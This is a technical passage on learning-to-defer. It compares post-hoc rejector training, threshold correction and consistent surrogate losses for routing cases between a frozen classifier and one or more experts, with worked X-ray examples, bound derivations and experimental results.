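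Suppose the network estimates the probability of its top label on the example X-ray as 0.85, when the true probability is 0.70, and the probability of the radiologist's error as 0.12, when the true probability is 0.10. With c0 = 0.05, the estimated loss is 0.15 for keeping the case and 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 for deferring it, so the network keeps it. The true losses are 0.30 and 0.15, so this decision raises the expected loss by 0.15. Because there are two labels, the estimates for both are off by 0.15, and the first sum in the theorem's bound is 0.30. The bound is then 1.05 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.355, more than twice the actual increase.

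Some of that slack is easy to remove. Misjudging the expert can affect each case only once, because only one of the two options compared is the expert. Checking the possible pairs of options shows that both constants, 1 + c0 and 2, can be replaced by 1. The rest is harder to remove because the theorem adds absolute errors, while the errors affect the decision only through their signed difference. If the network underestimates both error rates by 0.10, it compares 0.20 with 0.05 and still defers correctly. Two biased estimates can therefore give a good rejector if their biases match, although it would be unwise to rely on this.

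Theorem 2 takes the estimation errors as given, so it does not show whether training on the hybrid loss makes them small. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that links training loss to excess risk. Their loss has a softmax for the labels and a separate sigmoid for each expert, and with one expert and equal weights it equals the hybrid loss at c0 = 0. If its average value is within z of the minimum, the excess risk with no fee is at most 2√2 · √z. Halving this bound therefore requires reducing z to a quarter of its value.

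### Training only the rejector

The second method never asks how probable each label is. It freezes h, looks at where h was wrong, and trains r on the surrogate loss given earlier,

1{h(x) ≠ y} · φ(r(x)) + (1{m ≠ y} + c0) · φ(−r(x)).

To find the best r at a given x, let a = e_h(x) be the classifier's error rate and b = e_m(x) + c0 the expected loss from deferring. The average loss at x is a · φ(r) + b · φ(−r). Its slope is b · σ(r) − a · (1 − σ(r)), which is zero when

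σ(r*(x)) = a / (a + b) = e_h(x) / (e_h(x) + e_m(x) + c0).

Narasimhan and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 3 for a wider class of losses than the logistic one used here. The value is above 0.5 exactly when a is larger than b, so the sign of r*(x) gives the optimal decision. For the example X-ray, the value is 0.30/0.45 = 0.67 when c0 = 0.05, so the system defers, and 0.30/0.65 = 0.46 when c0 = 0.25, so it keeps the case.

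The lemma holds for any frozen classifier, however bad or badly calibrated, because a is the rate at which h is actually wrong. The frozen model that picks the less probable answer on the X-ray is wrong with probability 0.70, but it might still report a confidence of 0.70. With c0 = 0.25, threshold correction would then compare 0.30 with 0.35 and keep the case, at an expected loss of 0.70. A well-trained rejector outputs 0.70/1.05 = 0.67 and defers, at an expected loss of 0.35. The rejector can learn to do this only if its training cases include enough of these mistakes. As with Raghu and colleagues' error predictor, the classifier may make too few of them on images it was trained on.

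However, each trained rejector works for only one fee. The score r*(x) = log(a/b) depends on the ratio of the two expected losses, and changing the fee changes that ratio by different amounts for different cases. Compare the example X-ray with an easier one on which the model errs with probability 0.12 and the radiologist with probability 0.01. With c0 = 0.05, the ratios are 0.30/0.15 and 0.12/0.06, both equal to 2, so the X-rays get the same score. If the fee rises to 0.15, the system should still defer the first (0.30 against 0.25) but keep the second (0.12 against 0.16). No threshold on the old score can separate them, so the clinic has to retrain r.

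Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, object to post-hoc correction because it needs another round of training, and data for it, before deployment. This objection is reasonable for rejector training but much weaker for threshold correction, where a new fee only changes a constant. Even for rejector training, the extra round takes little compute because the large network stays frozen and only the deferral score changes.

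That score can also build on what the first stage has learned. For a network trained on the hybrid loss, the supplementary material sets

r(x) = g(x) + [1 − ε(x)] − max π_k(x)

and trains only g(x). If both estimates were exact, a constant g(x) = −c0 would give the right decision on every case, so g has to learn only the fee and the places where the estimates go wrong. With an ordinary classifier, which has no estimate of the expert, the formula shrinks to g(x) − max π_k(x), and g also has to learn how reliable the expert is.

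### The guarantee for a trained rejector

Theorem 4 is the counterpart of Theorem 2. Let z be the rejector's surrogate excess, meaning how far its average training loss lies above the lowest value that any function r could reach with this h. Then

L(h, r) − L* ≤ Ψ(z) + [error of h − lowest possible error],

where Ψ is an increasing function with Ψ(0) = 0. The theorem has two conditions. The surrogate φ must be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising it gives the right sign at every x, and the logistic loss meets this condition. The expert's cost, 1{m ≠ y} + c0, must also stay above some positive number. Since the expert is sometimes right, that number can be at most c0, so the theorem doesn't cover an expert who is free.

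The proof in the supplementary material divides by this minimum cost, so the bound is very loose when the cost is small. For the logistic loss, it gives Ψ(z) = (2 + c0) · √(2z/c0). With c0 = 0.05 and a surrogate excess of only 0.001, the bound is 0.41, which is larger than most error rates of practical interest.

The logistic loss doesn't need the division. A wrong decision at x raises the expected loss by |a − b|, and the surrogate excess at such an x is at least (a − b)²/(2(a + b)). Since a + b can't exceed 2 + c0, averaging over cases gives Ψ(z) = √(2(2 + c0)z). In the same example, this lowers the bound from 0.41 to about 0.064, and the bound also holds at c0 = 0. The condition on the fee therefore comes from the method of proof, not from any special problem with free experts.

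Nothing can shrink the term in square brackets once h is frozen. The term can also overstate the loss from using the frozen classifier, because it counts the classifier's mistakes on all cases, including those that go to the expert. On the X-ray, the frozen model's error rate is 0.70, which is 0.40 higher than the best classifier's. With c0 = 0.05, both systems would defer, so the difference adds no loss. With c0 = 0.25, the frozen system defers at a loss of 0.35 and the best system keeps the case at a loss of 0.30, so the frozen system's loss is only 0.05 higher.

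A small z requires a rejector flexible enough to approximate r*(x). If r has to be linear in the features and the optimal boundary is curved, z stays above some floor however much data there is.

### Which cases can teach the rejector

With one expert and no fee, many training cases carry no information about when to defer. On a single case, the loss takes one of four forms:

| Classifier | Expert | Training loss at c0 = 0 | Effect on r(x) |
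|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 | none |
| wrong | wrong | φ(r) + φ(−r) | pulls it towards 0 |
| wrong | right | φ(r) | pushes it up, towards deferring |
| right | wrong | φ(−r) | pushes it down, towards keeping |

Whether or not the system defers, the deferral loss is 0 if the classifier and the expert are both right and 1 if both are wrong. The decision affects the loss only when exactly one of them is right.

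Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, use this to turn the problem into ordinary binary classification. They drop every case on which the classifier and the expert are both right or both wrong, then train any standard classifier on the rest to predict whether the expert is the one who is right. On the example X-ray, suppose the model and the radiologist are wrong together with probability 0.05. Then only the model is wrong with probability 0.25, and only the radiologist with probability 0.05. The full loss gives σ(r*) = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and the reduced problem gives 0.25/0.30 = 0.83. Both values exceed 0.5, so both rules defer. Dropping the ties removes their pull towards 0 without ever changing the sign of r*.

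With only two labels, the ties are the cases where the model and the radiologist give the same answer. A clinic could therefore find the ties without knowing the true diagnosis, and pay for follow-up tests only where the two disagree.

Sometimes very few cases are left. Clivio and colleagues tried to determine which of two variables causes the other, using 102 pairs from a standard benchmark. The classifier was a statistical method, and the expert was either an LLM or simulated. Only 11 to 36 of about 50 training pairs remained. They chose a random forest, which copes fairly well with small samples, and gave it a numerical summary of the text describing each pair.

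Even so, the combination usually beat both of its parts. One statistical method was right on 69.2% of the test pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 75.1%, and the two combined on 79.5%. Choosing between them at random, with a fixed probability, gave 73.9%. But the test set had only 52 pairs, so the gain over GPT-4o alone was about two pairs. With a weaker statistical method, which was right on 44.2%, the combination reached 74.7%, slightly below GPT-4o alone.

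The reduction no longer works once there is a fee c0 for deferring. When the classifier and the expert are both right or both wrong, deferring incurs the fee without removing a mistake, so the rejector should now learn to keep these cases. Dropping these ties preserves how often the expert wins a disagreement but loses how often disagreements occur. On the X-ray, disagreements occur with probability 0.30 and the expert wins 83% of them, so deferring removes 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 mistakes on average, which justifies a fee of 0.05. If disagreements occurred with probability 0.06 and the expert still won 83% of them, deferring would remove only 0.04 mistakes on average and would not justify the fee. One way to keep this information is to fit a regression to the difference in correctness (1, 0 or −1), including the zeros.

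### The 2022 experiments

Narasimhan and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data and then on photographs. In every test the expert was a trained model, so the results provide little evidence about how the methods would work with human experts, who may use information that the classifier lacks.

The artificial cases were points in a plane, split equally between two groups. In one group, the two classes formed neighbouring clouds that a straight line could separate fairly well. In the other, they formed two concentric rings, which no straight line can separate. The classifier was linear. The expert was trained only on the rings and could use squares and products of the coordinates, so it could draw a curved boundary there. Narasimhan and colleagues varied c0 from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05 and ran 250 trials, each with new data.

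At most deferral rates, rejector training matched or beat both joint losses and beat threshold correction. The paper attributes threshold correction's weaker results to the linear model, which cannot estimate the label probabilities reliably. A line that separates the two clouds also cuts through the rings, so the model can be confident about ring points far from the line even though its accuracy there is barely better than chance. Threshold correction relies on this confidence, while rejector training uses the model's actual mistakes. Chow's rule, which ignores the expert's error, did much worse than threshold correction when many cases went to the expert.

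On photographs the order of the two post-hoc methods reversed. The classifier was again a small network trained on all classes, and the expert was a larger one trained on only some of them:

| Dataset | Classifier | Expert | Expert's training classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8 | ResNet-56 | 5 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-8 | ResNet-56 | 50 of 100 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-v2 | EfficientNet-B0 | dogs only |

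Both post-hoc methods were more accurate than the joint losses at most deferral rates, most clearly when a high fee meant that few cases went to the expert. At these low deferral rates, the joint losses did worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred, so underfitting lost them more accuracy than the expert could restore. Chow's rule again did badly at high deferral rates because it sent the specialists many images from classes they had never seen.

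Threshold correction performed slightly better than training only the rejector. Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that on these datasets a deep network can estimate the label probabilities and the expert's error well enough. That would explain the reversal. If the estimates π and ε are good, applying the optimal rule to them leaves little for a trained rejector to correct. Threshold correction also learns from every answer the expert gives, whereas rejector training with a small fee gives almost no weight to cases that both the classifier and the expert get right.

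However, the two methods started from different networks. Threshold correction used one trained on the hybrid loss, while rejector training used one trained on the joint softmax loss with no fee, so some of the slight advantage could come from the better starting network. In the supplementary material, the researchers tested the methods with different starting losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One of the two methods that started from the hybrid loss performed best at most deferral rates, but which one varied.

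Those extra runs matter more for anyone whose classifier is already fixed. In some of them, the rejector was trained on an ordinary classifier that had learned without the expert's answers, and at most fees this did worse than the versions whose first stage had used them. At almost every deferral rate, at least one of the new methods also beat the confidence-comparison baseline, which used a linear model of the expert's accuracy on top of the frozen embedding. So part of the success in 2022 came from using the expert's answers in the first stage, which is impossible with a model that someone else has trained. The rejectors in these runs were linear in the embedding, and a more flexible one might have recovered some of the loss.

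The last experiments used cascades, in which a small model passes hard cases to a larger one trained on all classes, and the fee represents computing time. Both post-hoc methods clearly beat the joint losses when the computing budget was tight. They matched or slightly beat Chow's rule. Their small advantage over Chow's rule fits the theory, because that rule is exact when the expert is equally reliable on every input, and a large model that is accurate on every kind of image comes close to this. For such a cascade, thresholding the small model's confidence works almost as well as a rule that also models the large one.

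All the networks in these tests use designs published in 2019 or earlier, so their accuracy doesn't indicate how accurate current systems are. The ranking of the two post-hoc methods depends on how well a model estimates probabilities, so it needs to be rechecked for each new classifier.

### Joint losses that no longer underfit

The comparison with joint training became dated sooner. Narasimhan and colleagues had beaten losses with a defect that Liu and colleagues repaired two years later. In the repaired version, the fee adds weight only to the label that the network currently ranks highest, and only when the expert is wrong. As a result, the gap between that label and the others no longer shrinks as the number of classes grows. Liu and colleagues prove that the repaired losses are still consistent.

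They tested the repair on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on half the classes and guessed on the rest. With c0 = 0.10, the repair lowered the deferral loss of the joint softmax from 0.222 to 0.206. With c0 = 0.40, the deferral loss fell from 0.353 to 0.244 for the joint softmax and from 0.507 to 0.252 for the one-versus-all loss. With the repair, the classifier's own accuracy stayed about the same as the fee rose, instead of falling.

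Liu and colleagues did not run the post-hoc methods because, they said, those need extra training. The 2022 results therefore show that post-hoc correction beats a joint loss with label smoothing, but not whether it beats a joint loss without it. The ability to reuse a classifier, or to change the fee without retraining it, is still a strong reason to prefer post-hoc correction, but avoiding underfitting no longer is.

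With several experts, the problem returns in another form, and setting c0 = 0 no longer avoids it. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that the joint softmax divides each label's target probability by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. The divisor is 1.9 for one expert with an accuracy of 0.90 and 10 for ten such experts. In a test on ImageNet, they added experts one by one, each a specialist in five dog breeds. The pool became more capable, but the classifier and then the combined system became less accurate.

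Training the first stage on that loss without a deferral penalty, as Narasimhan and colleagues did for rejector training, would damage the classifier. The hybrid structure avoids this because each expert has its own sigmoid, so it takes no probability away from the labels. Montreuil and colleagues found that a hybrid system stayed at about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 largely redundant simulated experts, while the joint softmax got worse as the number of experts grew.

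However, an accurate classifier does not guarantee good deferrals. On a dataset of forest types with five models as experts, Montreuil and colleagues' classifier was right on 94.1% of cases and the full system on 93.4%, so the system would have been more accurate if it had never deferred.

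## Two-stage surrogate losses with consistency guarantees

A clinic with a frozen classifier may have several experts to choose from, such as a trainee, a senior radiologist and a larger model. Narasimhan and colleagues' rejector decides only whether to ask one particular expert. In 2023 Mao and colleagues proposed a family of losses for training a rejector to choose among several. They also proved guarantees for limited classes of rejectors, such as linear functions or networks of a given size, whereas earlier consistency results assumed that the rejector could be any function.

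### Keeping a case as one of the classes

The idea is to treat deferral as a classification problem in which the classes are the available options. Option 0 is to keep the case, and option j is to send it to expert j. Let m_j be that expert's answer and c_j the fee for asking. Keeping the case earns a reward of 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Asking expert j earns

w_j = 1 − 1{m_j ≠ y} − c_j.

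Each option's reward is 1 minus its deferral loss, so the option with the highest expected reward also has the lowest expected loss.

The router gives each expert a score r_j(x), while keeping always has a score of 0. If no expert scores above 0, the system keeps the case. Otherwise it asks the expert with the highest score. (Mao and colleagues use the opposite sign.) A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

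- q_0(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ_i exp r_i(x)) for keeping the case;
- q_j(x) = exp r_j(x) / (1 + Σ_i exp r_i(x)) for asking expert j.

The logistic version of the second-stage loss is then

−1{h(x) = y} · log q_0(x) − Σ_j w_j · log q_j(x).

This is ordinary cross-entropy with two changes: several options can be correct at once, and each counts in proportion to its reward. With one expert it becomes

1{h(x) = y} · φ(−r(x)) + (1 − 1{m ≠ y} − c0) · φ(r(x)),

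where φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) as before.

On the example X-ray with c0 = 0.05, the expected reward is 0.70 for keeping the case and 0.85 for deferring it. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards, so the best rejector has σ(r*(x)) = 0.85 / (0.70 + 0.85) = 0.55, and the system defers. With c0 = 0.25, the value is 0.65/1.35 = 0.48, and the system keeps the case. Suppose c0 is 0.05 again and the system can also defer to a trainee who is right with probability 0.80 and charges 0.02, which gives an expected reward of 0.78. The best probabilities are then about 0.30 for keeping the X-ray, 0.36 for the senior radiologist and 0.33 for the trainee, so the system defers to the senior radiologist.

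This version needs only the classifier's label. A second version sets the score for keeping the case to the classifier's highest raw score instead of 0, and the router learns the scores that are compared with it. The second version suits a clinic that can see the raw scores, and Mao and colleagues used it in their experiments.

Fees cause a problem in both versions. When the expert is wrong, the reward is −c0, and the loss contains the term −c0 · φ(r), which falls without limit as r becomes more negative. Averaged over many similar X-rays, the positive rewards outweigh this term, but a network large enough to memorise individual training cases could push the loss towards minus infinity. Mao and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorems by assuming that no option costs more than 1, which rules out an expert whose mistakes cost 1 plus a fee. A simple fix is to add c0 to the reward of every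 option, including keeping. The rewards on the X-ray become 0.75 and 0.90, and the difference between them doesn't change. Narasimhan and colleagues had already written the joint softmax loss this way, subtracting each cost from an upper bound of 1 + c0.

### Weighting by rewards or by costs

The rejector loss of 2022 uses costs as weights where the 2023 loss uses rewards. Let a = e_h(x) and b = e_m(x) + c0 again be the expected losses from keeping and deferring. The best rejectors satisfy

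- σ(r*(x)) = a / (a + b) under the cost-weighted loss;
- σ(r*(x)) = (1 − b) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)) under the reward-weighted loss.

Both values exceed 0.5 exactly when a is larger than b, so both losses lead to the same decision. For the example X-ray, the values are 0.67 and 0.55.

The losses differ only in how they treat ties, as a list of the four possible training cases with c0 = 0 makes plain:

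| Classifier | Expert | Cost-weighted loss | Reward-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 | φ(r) + φ(−r) |
| wrong | wrong | φ(r) + φ(−r) | 0 |
| wrong | right | φ(r) | φ(r) |
| right | wrong | φ(−r) | φ(−r) |

A tie, where the classifier and the expert are both right or both wrong, pulls r(x) towards 0 whenever its loss is not zero. Under cost weighting this happens when both are wrong, and under reward weighting when both are right. If the classifier and the expert are both accurate, they are both right in most cases. Suppose the model errs on 2% of a group of easy X-rays and the radiologist on 1%, with no fee. The cost-weighted target is again 0.67, but the reward-weighted target is 0.99/1.97, or 0.503. A network trained on finite data can easily end up on the wrong side of 0.5 when its target is 0.503. On very hard cases, reward weighting has the advantage. If the model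 errs 90% of the time and the radiologist 80%, the cost-weighted target is 0.53 and the reward-weighted target is 0.67.

The example X-ray falls between these extremes. A rejector score of 0 favors neither predicting nor deferring. At that score, the expected surrogate loss on this X-ray is 0.025 above the minimum under cost weighting and 0.007 above it under reward weighting, so getting this X-ray right reduces the training loss less when the weights are rewards.

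Rewards have the practical advantage of extending to any number of experts by adding terms. Costs don't extend so easily, because a mistake by one of three options is no reason to prefer either of the other two. But Montreuil and colleagues showed for the joint softmax loss that each correct expert adds its own term to a case's gradient, so a case that six of eight experts get right counts seven times as much as in ordinary classification. The 2023 loss also has one term for every correct option, so it weights cases in the same way. The cases with the most influence on the router are therefore those on which almost any choice would do. This can't damage the classifier, though, because it is frozen.

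### Bayes-consistency, H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

A Bayes-consistent surrogate leads to the best possible deferral loss if training reaches the lowest surrogate loss any function could achieve. But real routers come from a limited class, and training stops short of the minimum even within that class. Bayes-consistency doesn't bound how far such a router's deferral loss is above the best possible.

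An H-consistency bound is more specific. For every model in the class H, it guarantees that

excess deferral loss + its gap ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + its gap).

Each excess is relative to the best model in H, and Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. The "gap" is the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss that a single model in H can reach minus the lowest average loss possible if a different model in H could handle each case.

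Suppose a clinic uses a threshold rejector, which compares one feature of the image with a cutoff and may defer on either side of it. Three kinds of X-ray are equally common, with feature values 1, 2 and 3, and the system should defer at 1 and 3 and keep at 2. Some threshold gives the right decision for any one of these values, but even the best threshold is wrong for one of the three. If a wrong decision adds 0.15 to the expected loss at that value, the minimizability gap of the deferral loss is 0.15/3 = 0.05.

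The approximation error, a more familiar quantity, is the difference in expected loss between the best model in H and the best of all functions. In the threshold example it is also 0.05, but for surrogate losses it can be larger than the minimizability gap. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, illustrates this with a classifier whose scores must stay between −Λ and Λ. With an exponential loss and labels that x fully determines, the loss on each case can't fall below exp(−Λ), which is 0.135 for Λ = 2. The approximation error includes this 0.135, but the minimizability gap doesn't, because choosing a different model in H for each case would not reduce it. The gap is never larger than the approximation error, so a bound that uses the gap is at least as tight.

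The surrogate's gap can still make a bound useless. With Γ(t) = √(2t), a gap of 0.04 keeps the right-hand side above 0.28 however well training goes. The gap also depends on the true distribution of cases, so a clinic usually can't compute it. If H contains all functions, both gaps are 0, and the bound implies Bayes-consistency.

### The main theorem and its two parts

Let ε1 be the excess of the classifier's training loss over its minimum and ε2 the excess of the second-stage loss for that classifier. Let A be 1 plus the sum of the experts' highest possible rewards, and B the sum of their lowest possible rewards. When the surrogates' gaps are 0, Mao and colleagues' theorem reduces to

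L(h, r) − L* ≤ Γ1(ε1) + A · Γ2(ε2 / B),

where L* is now the lowest deferral loss within the class of models. With the logistic loss in both stages, Γ1(t) = Γ2(t) = √(2t).

The proof divides the excess loss at each x into a part due to the router and a part due to the classifier. The router's part is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best decision for the given classifier. With h fixed, choosing an option is a weighted classification problem. Dividing each expected reward by their sum, W(x), gives numbers that sum to 1, like class probabilities, so a bound for ordinary classification applies. Multiplying that bound by W(x) converts it back into a bound on deferral loss.

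That bound was not available in 2023 because existing proofs let every class's score vary freely, whereas here the score for keeping is fixed. Mao and colleagues therefore worked with the softmax probabilities. They compared the original router with one that shifts probability between the option the original chose and the best option, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. This shift is possible even with one score fixed, because raising all the experts' scores together lowers q_0(x).

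The classifier's part compares the best decision available with this h to the best decision available with the best h. If the cheapest expert has an expected loss of d, the difference is

min(e_h, d) − min(e_best, d), which is at most e_h − e_best.

The theorem uses the right-hand side, which overstates this part in the same way as Narasimhan and colleagues' bound.

### How loose the bound is

Suppose the radiologist is always right and charges 0.05. The reward for deferring is then always 0.95, so A = 1.95 and B = 0.95. If both training losses are within 0.01 of their minimums, the theorem limits the excess deferral loss to 0.14 + 0.28 = 0.42. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.01, both losses would have to be within about 0.000006 of their minimums.

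A radiologist who sometimes errs is a bigger problem. If a wrong reading has a loss of 1, the lowest reward is 0. B is the sum of the lowest rewards, so with one or more such experts and no others, B is 0 and the bound is infinite. Mao and colleagues' version with a score of 0 for keeping requires every lowest reward to be above 0, so it excludes this loss. Weighting the expert's mistakes half as much as the classifier's would make B positive. With the fee of 0.05, the rewards would lie between 0.45 and 0.95, and the bound in the same example would be 0.55. But this would change the goal, since the system would defer too often.

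The bound becomes infinite because of a late step in the proof, and a small change avoids this. For the logistic loss, the router's excess deferral loss at x is at most W(x) · √(2ε(x) / W(x)), where ε(x) is its excess surrogate loss there. Mao and colleagues then replace the first W(x) with its highest possible value and the second with its lowest. Simplifying first gives √(2 · W(x) · ε(x)), which has no division. With one expert, W(x) is at most 2, so the router's term is at most 2√ε2, or 0.20 for ε2 = 0.01, even if a wrong reading incurs a loss of 1. With J experts, it is at most √(2(1 + J) · ε2). The same cancellation fixed the bound for the cost-weighted loss.

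The square-root bound can be almost exact on a single X-ray. In the example with c0 = 0.05, W(x) is 1.55. A rejector that scores just below 0 wrongly keeps the case, which adds 0.15 to the expected loss. Its surrogate excess is 0.0073, so the bound is √(2 × 1.55 × 0.0073), which is also 0.15. If the score is instead 1.5, well above the ideal 0.19, the system defers correctly and adds nothing to the deferral loss, but the surrogate excess is 0.295 and the bound is 0.96. The bound is loose here because it must also hold when all of the surrogate excess comes from decisions that are only just wrong.

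Other losses change the shape of the bound. The mean absolute error, for example, replaces −log q with 1 − q, which makes Γ2 linear and removes both A and B. The router's term is then (1 + J) · ε2, or 0.02 with one expert and ε2 = 0.01. However, the slope of this loss is proportional to q(1 − q), so the loss is nearly flat where the router is confidently wrong. Gradient-based training may therefore be slow to correct such mistakes, and the smaller bound for a given ε2 helps little if ε2 is harder to reduce.

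### Zero-loss guarantees under constant costs

Even when the class contains a system with zero deferral loss, an H-consistency bound doesn't ensure that training finds it, because the surrogate's gap can remain above 0. Realizable H-consistency covers this case.

Mao and colleagues proved this guarantee in 2023 for the logistic version of their loss under two conditions. The model class must be closed under scaling, so multiplying a model's scores by any number gives another model in the class. Each expert must also have a constant cost, whether its answer is right or wrong.

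Constant costs leave the router almost nothing to learn. If every cost is positive, any deferral makes the loss positive, so zero loss requires a classifier that is right on every case without deferring. If one expert has zero cost, even when wrong, the system can reach zero loss by sending that expert every case. Neither situation resembles a clinic where the model reads some X-rays correctly and the radiologist reads others. A constant cost does not depend on the expert's answers, so the problem reduces to Chow's setting.

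The published proof also has a gap. Mao and colleagues multiply the router's scores by an ever larger factor and conclude that the second-stage loss approaches 0. A counterexample is a classifier that is always right, paired with an expert that has a constant cost of 0.05. The loss on each case is φ(−r) + 0.95 · φ(r), because deferring still has a reward of 0.95. This is about 9.5 at r = −10, and it grows as r decreases further. The minimum is at r = log 0.95, or about −0.05. Since that is below 0, the router never defers, and the theorem's conclusion holds for any class of routers that includes constant functions. It can fail for other classes. For example, a linear router with no intercept may be unable to stay near −0.05 on every case, and its best fit can then defer some cases unnecessarily.

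### Zero-loss guarantees when errors have a cost

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) returned to the problem in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, where they note that the 2023 guarantee does not extend to costs based on the expert's errors, which are the costs of most interest.

A small example shows how the 2023 loss fails. Suppose asking the radiologist is free and the rejector is linear in one feature of the image:

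| Share of X-rays | Feature value | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | only the model |
| 5% | 1 | only the radiologist |
| 90% | 10 | both |

The rejector r(x) = 2x − 1, where x is the feature value, makes no mistakes. Minimising the reward-weighted logistic loss gives a different line, with scores of about −0.11 at x = 0, −0.10 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 10. The system therefore keeps the X-rays at x = 1, which only the radiologist reads correctly, and is wrong on 5% of all cases. The large group of ties pulls the line towards 0 at x = 10, which leaves it too flat to cross 0 between the other two groups.

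Cost weighting removes the problem, because cases that the classifier and the expert both get right have no weight. Multiplying 2x − 1 by ever larger numbers then brings the loss as close to 0 as desired. In 2025 Mao and colleagues proved this in general for two options, provided the class of routers is closed under scaling. They count the classifier as one of the experts, so "two experts" in their paper can mean the classifier and one radiologist. In that case their loss is the same as the rejector loss that Narasimhan and colleagues published in 2022, so the theorem adds a guarantee to an existing method. Unlike the 2023 result, it doesn't require a perfect classifier, only a router in the class that always picks a correct option. If there is a fee for asking the expert, zero loss is still impossible unless the router keeps every case, so the guarantee matters mainly when asking is free.

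The 2025 paper also gives an H-consistency bound for the two-option loss. For the logistic loss, it has the same form as Narasimhan and colleagues' bound, including the division by a quantity that shrinks with the fee. For the hinge loss, φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), Γ is the identity and the constants drop out, so if the gaps are 0, the excess deferral loss is no larger than the excess surrogate loss.

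#### More than two options

With K options, counting the classifier, Mao and colleagues weight the cross-entropy term of each option by

(sum of the other options' costs) − (K − 2).

For K = 2, this is the cost of the other option. For larger K, their realizable guarantee assumes that costs are pure errors and that at most one option is right in each case. If exactly one is right, its weight is 1 and the other weights are 0, so the router learns to predict the correct option.

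Under that assumption, though, the reward-weighted loss of 2023 has the same weights as the new loss, because the two differ only on cases that every option gets wrong. A distribution with a zero-loss router has no such cases. The 2023 loss therefore has the new guarantee wherever it applies, apart from how each method sets the score for keeping. The 2023 loss failed because of ties between correct options, and the assumption removes those ties.

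The assumption is reasonable for narrow specialists with separate fields, but not for a model and two radiologists who all read most X-rays correctly. When all three are right, each weight is 0 − 1 = −1, and the loss on that case falls without limit as the router's probability for any one option approaches 0. The H-consistency bound for more than two options requires nonnegative weights, so it doesn't cover this case.

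#### Fewer cases near the boundary

The 2025 paper improves the square-root bounds when few cases lie near the break-even point. Let γ(x) be the difference in expected loss between the best option and the next best, which is 0.15 for the example X-ray when c0 = 0.05. The improvement depends on how common small values of γ(x) are:

- With no restriction, the bound grows with the excess surrogate loss to the power 1/2.
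- If the share of cases with γ(x) below t is at most proportional to t, the power rises to 2/3.
- If γ(x) never falls below some fixed positive value, the power is 1.

Ignoring constants, these powers give bounds of 0.032, 0.010 and 0.001 for an excess surrogate loss of 0.001. The result also requires the class to contain a router that does as well as the best possible function. Under these conditions, it supports the earlier observation that a square-root bound is pessimistic unless many decisions are close.

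### Experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

In 2023 Mao and colleagues tested their loss on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. The classifier and the router were both ResNet-4, a very small network, so the classifier left plenty of room for improvement. The experts were ResNet-10, ResNet-16 and ResNet-28, added in order of size. In half of the tests, asking an expert was free. In the rest the fee rose with the expert's size, from 0.10 to 0.14 on SVHN and from 0.30 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, averaged over three runs:

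| Dataset | Fee | Classifier alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | none | 91.12% | 91.85% | 92.77% | 93.30% |
| SVHN | 0.10 to 0.14 | 91.12% | 91.66% | 92.05% | 92.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 70.56% | 72.63% | 75.84% | 77.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 to 0.34 | 70.56% | 71.73% | 72.31% | 72.42% |

Accuracy rises with every added expert, and the standard deviation across runs is at most 0.35 points. The router therefore finds images on which an expert does better than the frozen classifier.

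The results are less informative about how good the routing is. Each added expert was larger than the last, so the improvement could come from having a better expert available rather than from choosing well among three. The paper does not report the accuracy of the experts on their own. If ResNet-28 alone classified more than 77.68% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, sending it every image would have beaten the router in the tests without a fee.

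With a fee, the objective includes both accuracy and the total fees, but the paper doesn't report the deferral rates needed to calculate that total. On CIFAR-10, the three experts raised accuracy by 1.86 percentage points, and the fee was at least 0.30 per deferral. The system could therefore match or improve on the classifier's deferral loss only if it deferred no more than about 6% of the images. On SVHN, the limit is about 11%.

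The experiments also do not test the H-consistency bound. Without a fee, an expert's mistake costs exactly 1, so B is 0 and the bound is infinite. If the fees were added to the cost of an error, as in the joint-training experiments in Mao's thesis, a mistake cost more than 1, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The 2025 paper supplied a comparison, although only with the 2023 loss. It used ResNet-16 networks, three experts with their own areas of expertise and no fees, and it averaged five runs:

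| Dataset | 2023 loss | 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92% | 93.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.99% | 68.70% |
| SVHN | 96.30% | 96.47% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.81% | 46.62% |

The newer loss did better on all four datasets, by 0.17 to 0.81 percentage points, and each difference is larger than the standard deviation across runs. However, the gains are hard to attribute to the new guarantee. It applies only if no two experts are ever right on the same image, and in that case the losses differ only on images that all the experts get wrong.

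### Could earlier methods use a pre-trained classifier?

The 2023 experiments included no competing methods because Mao and colleagues knew of no established baselines for the two-stage setting. They ruled out the post-hoc methods of Narasimhan and colleagues, arguing that these do not apply to a classifier already trained with a standard loss such as cross-entropy.

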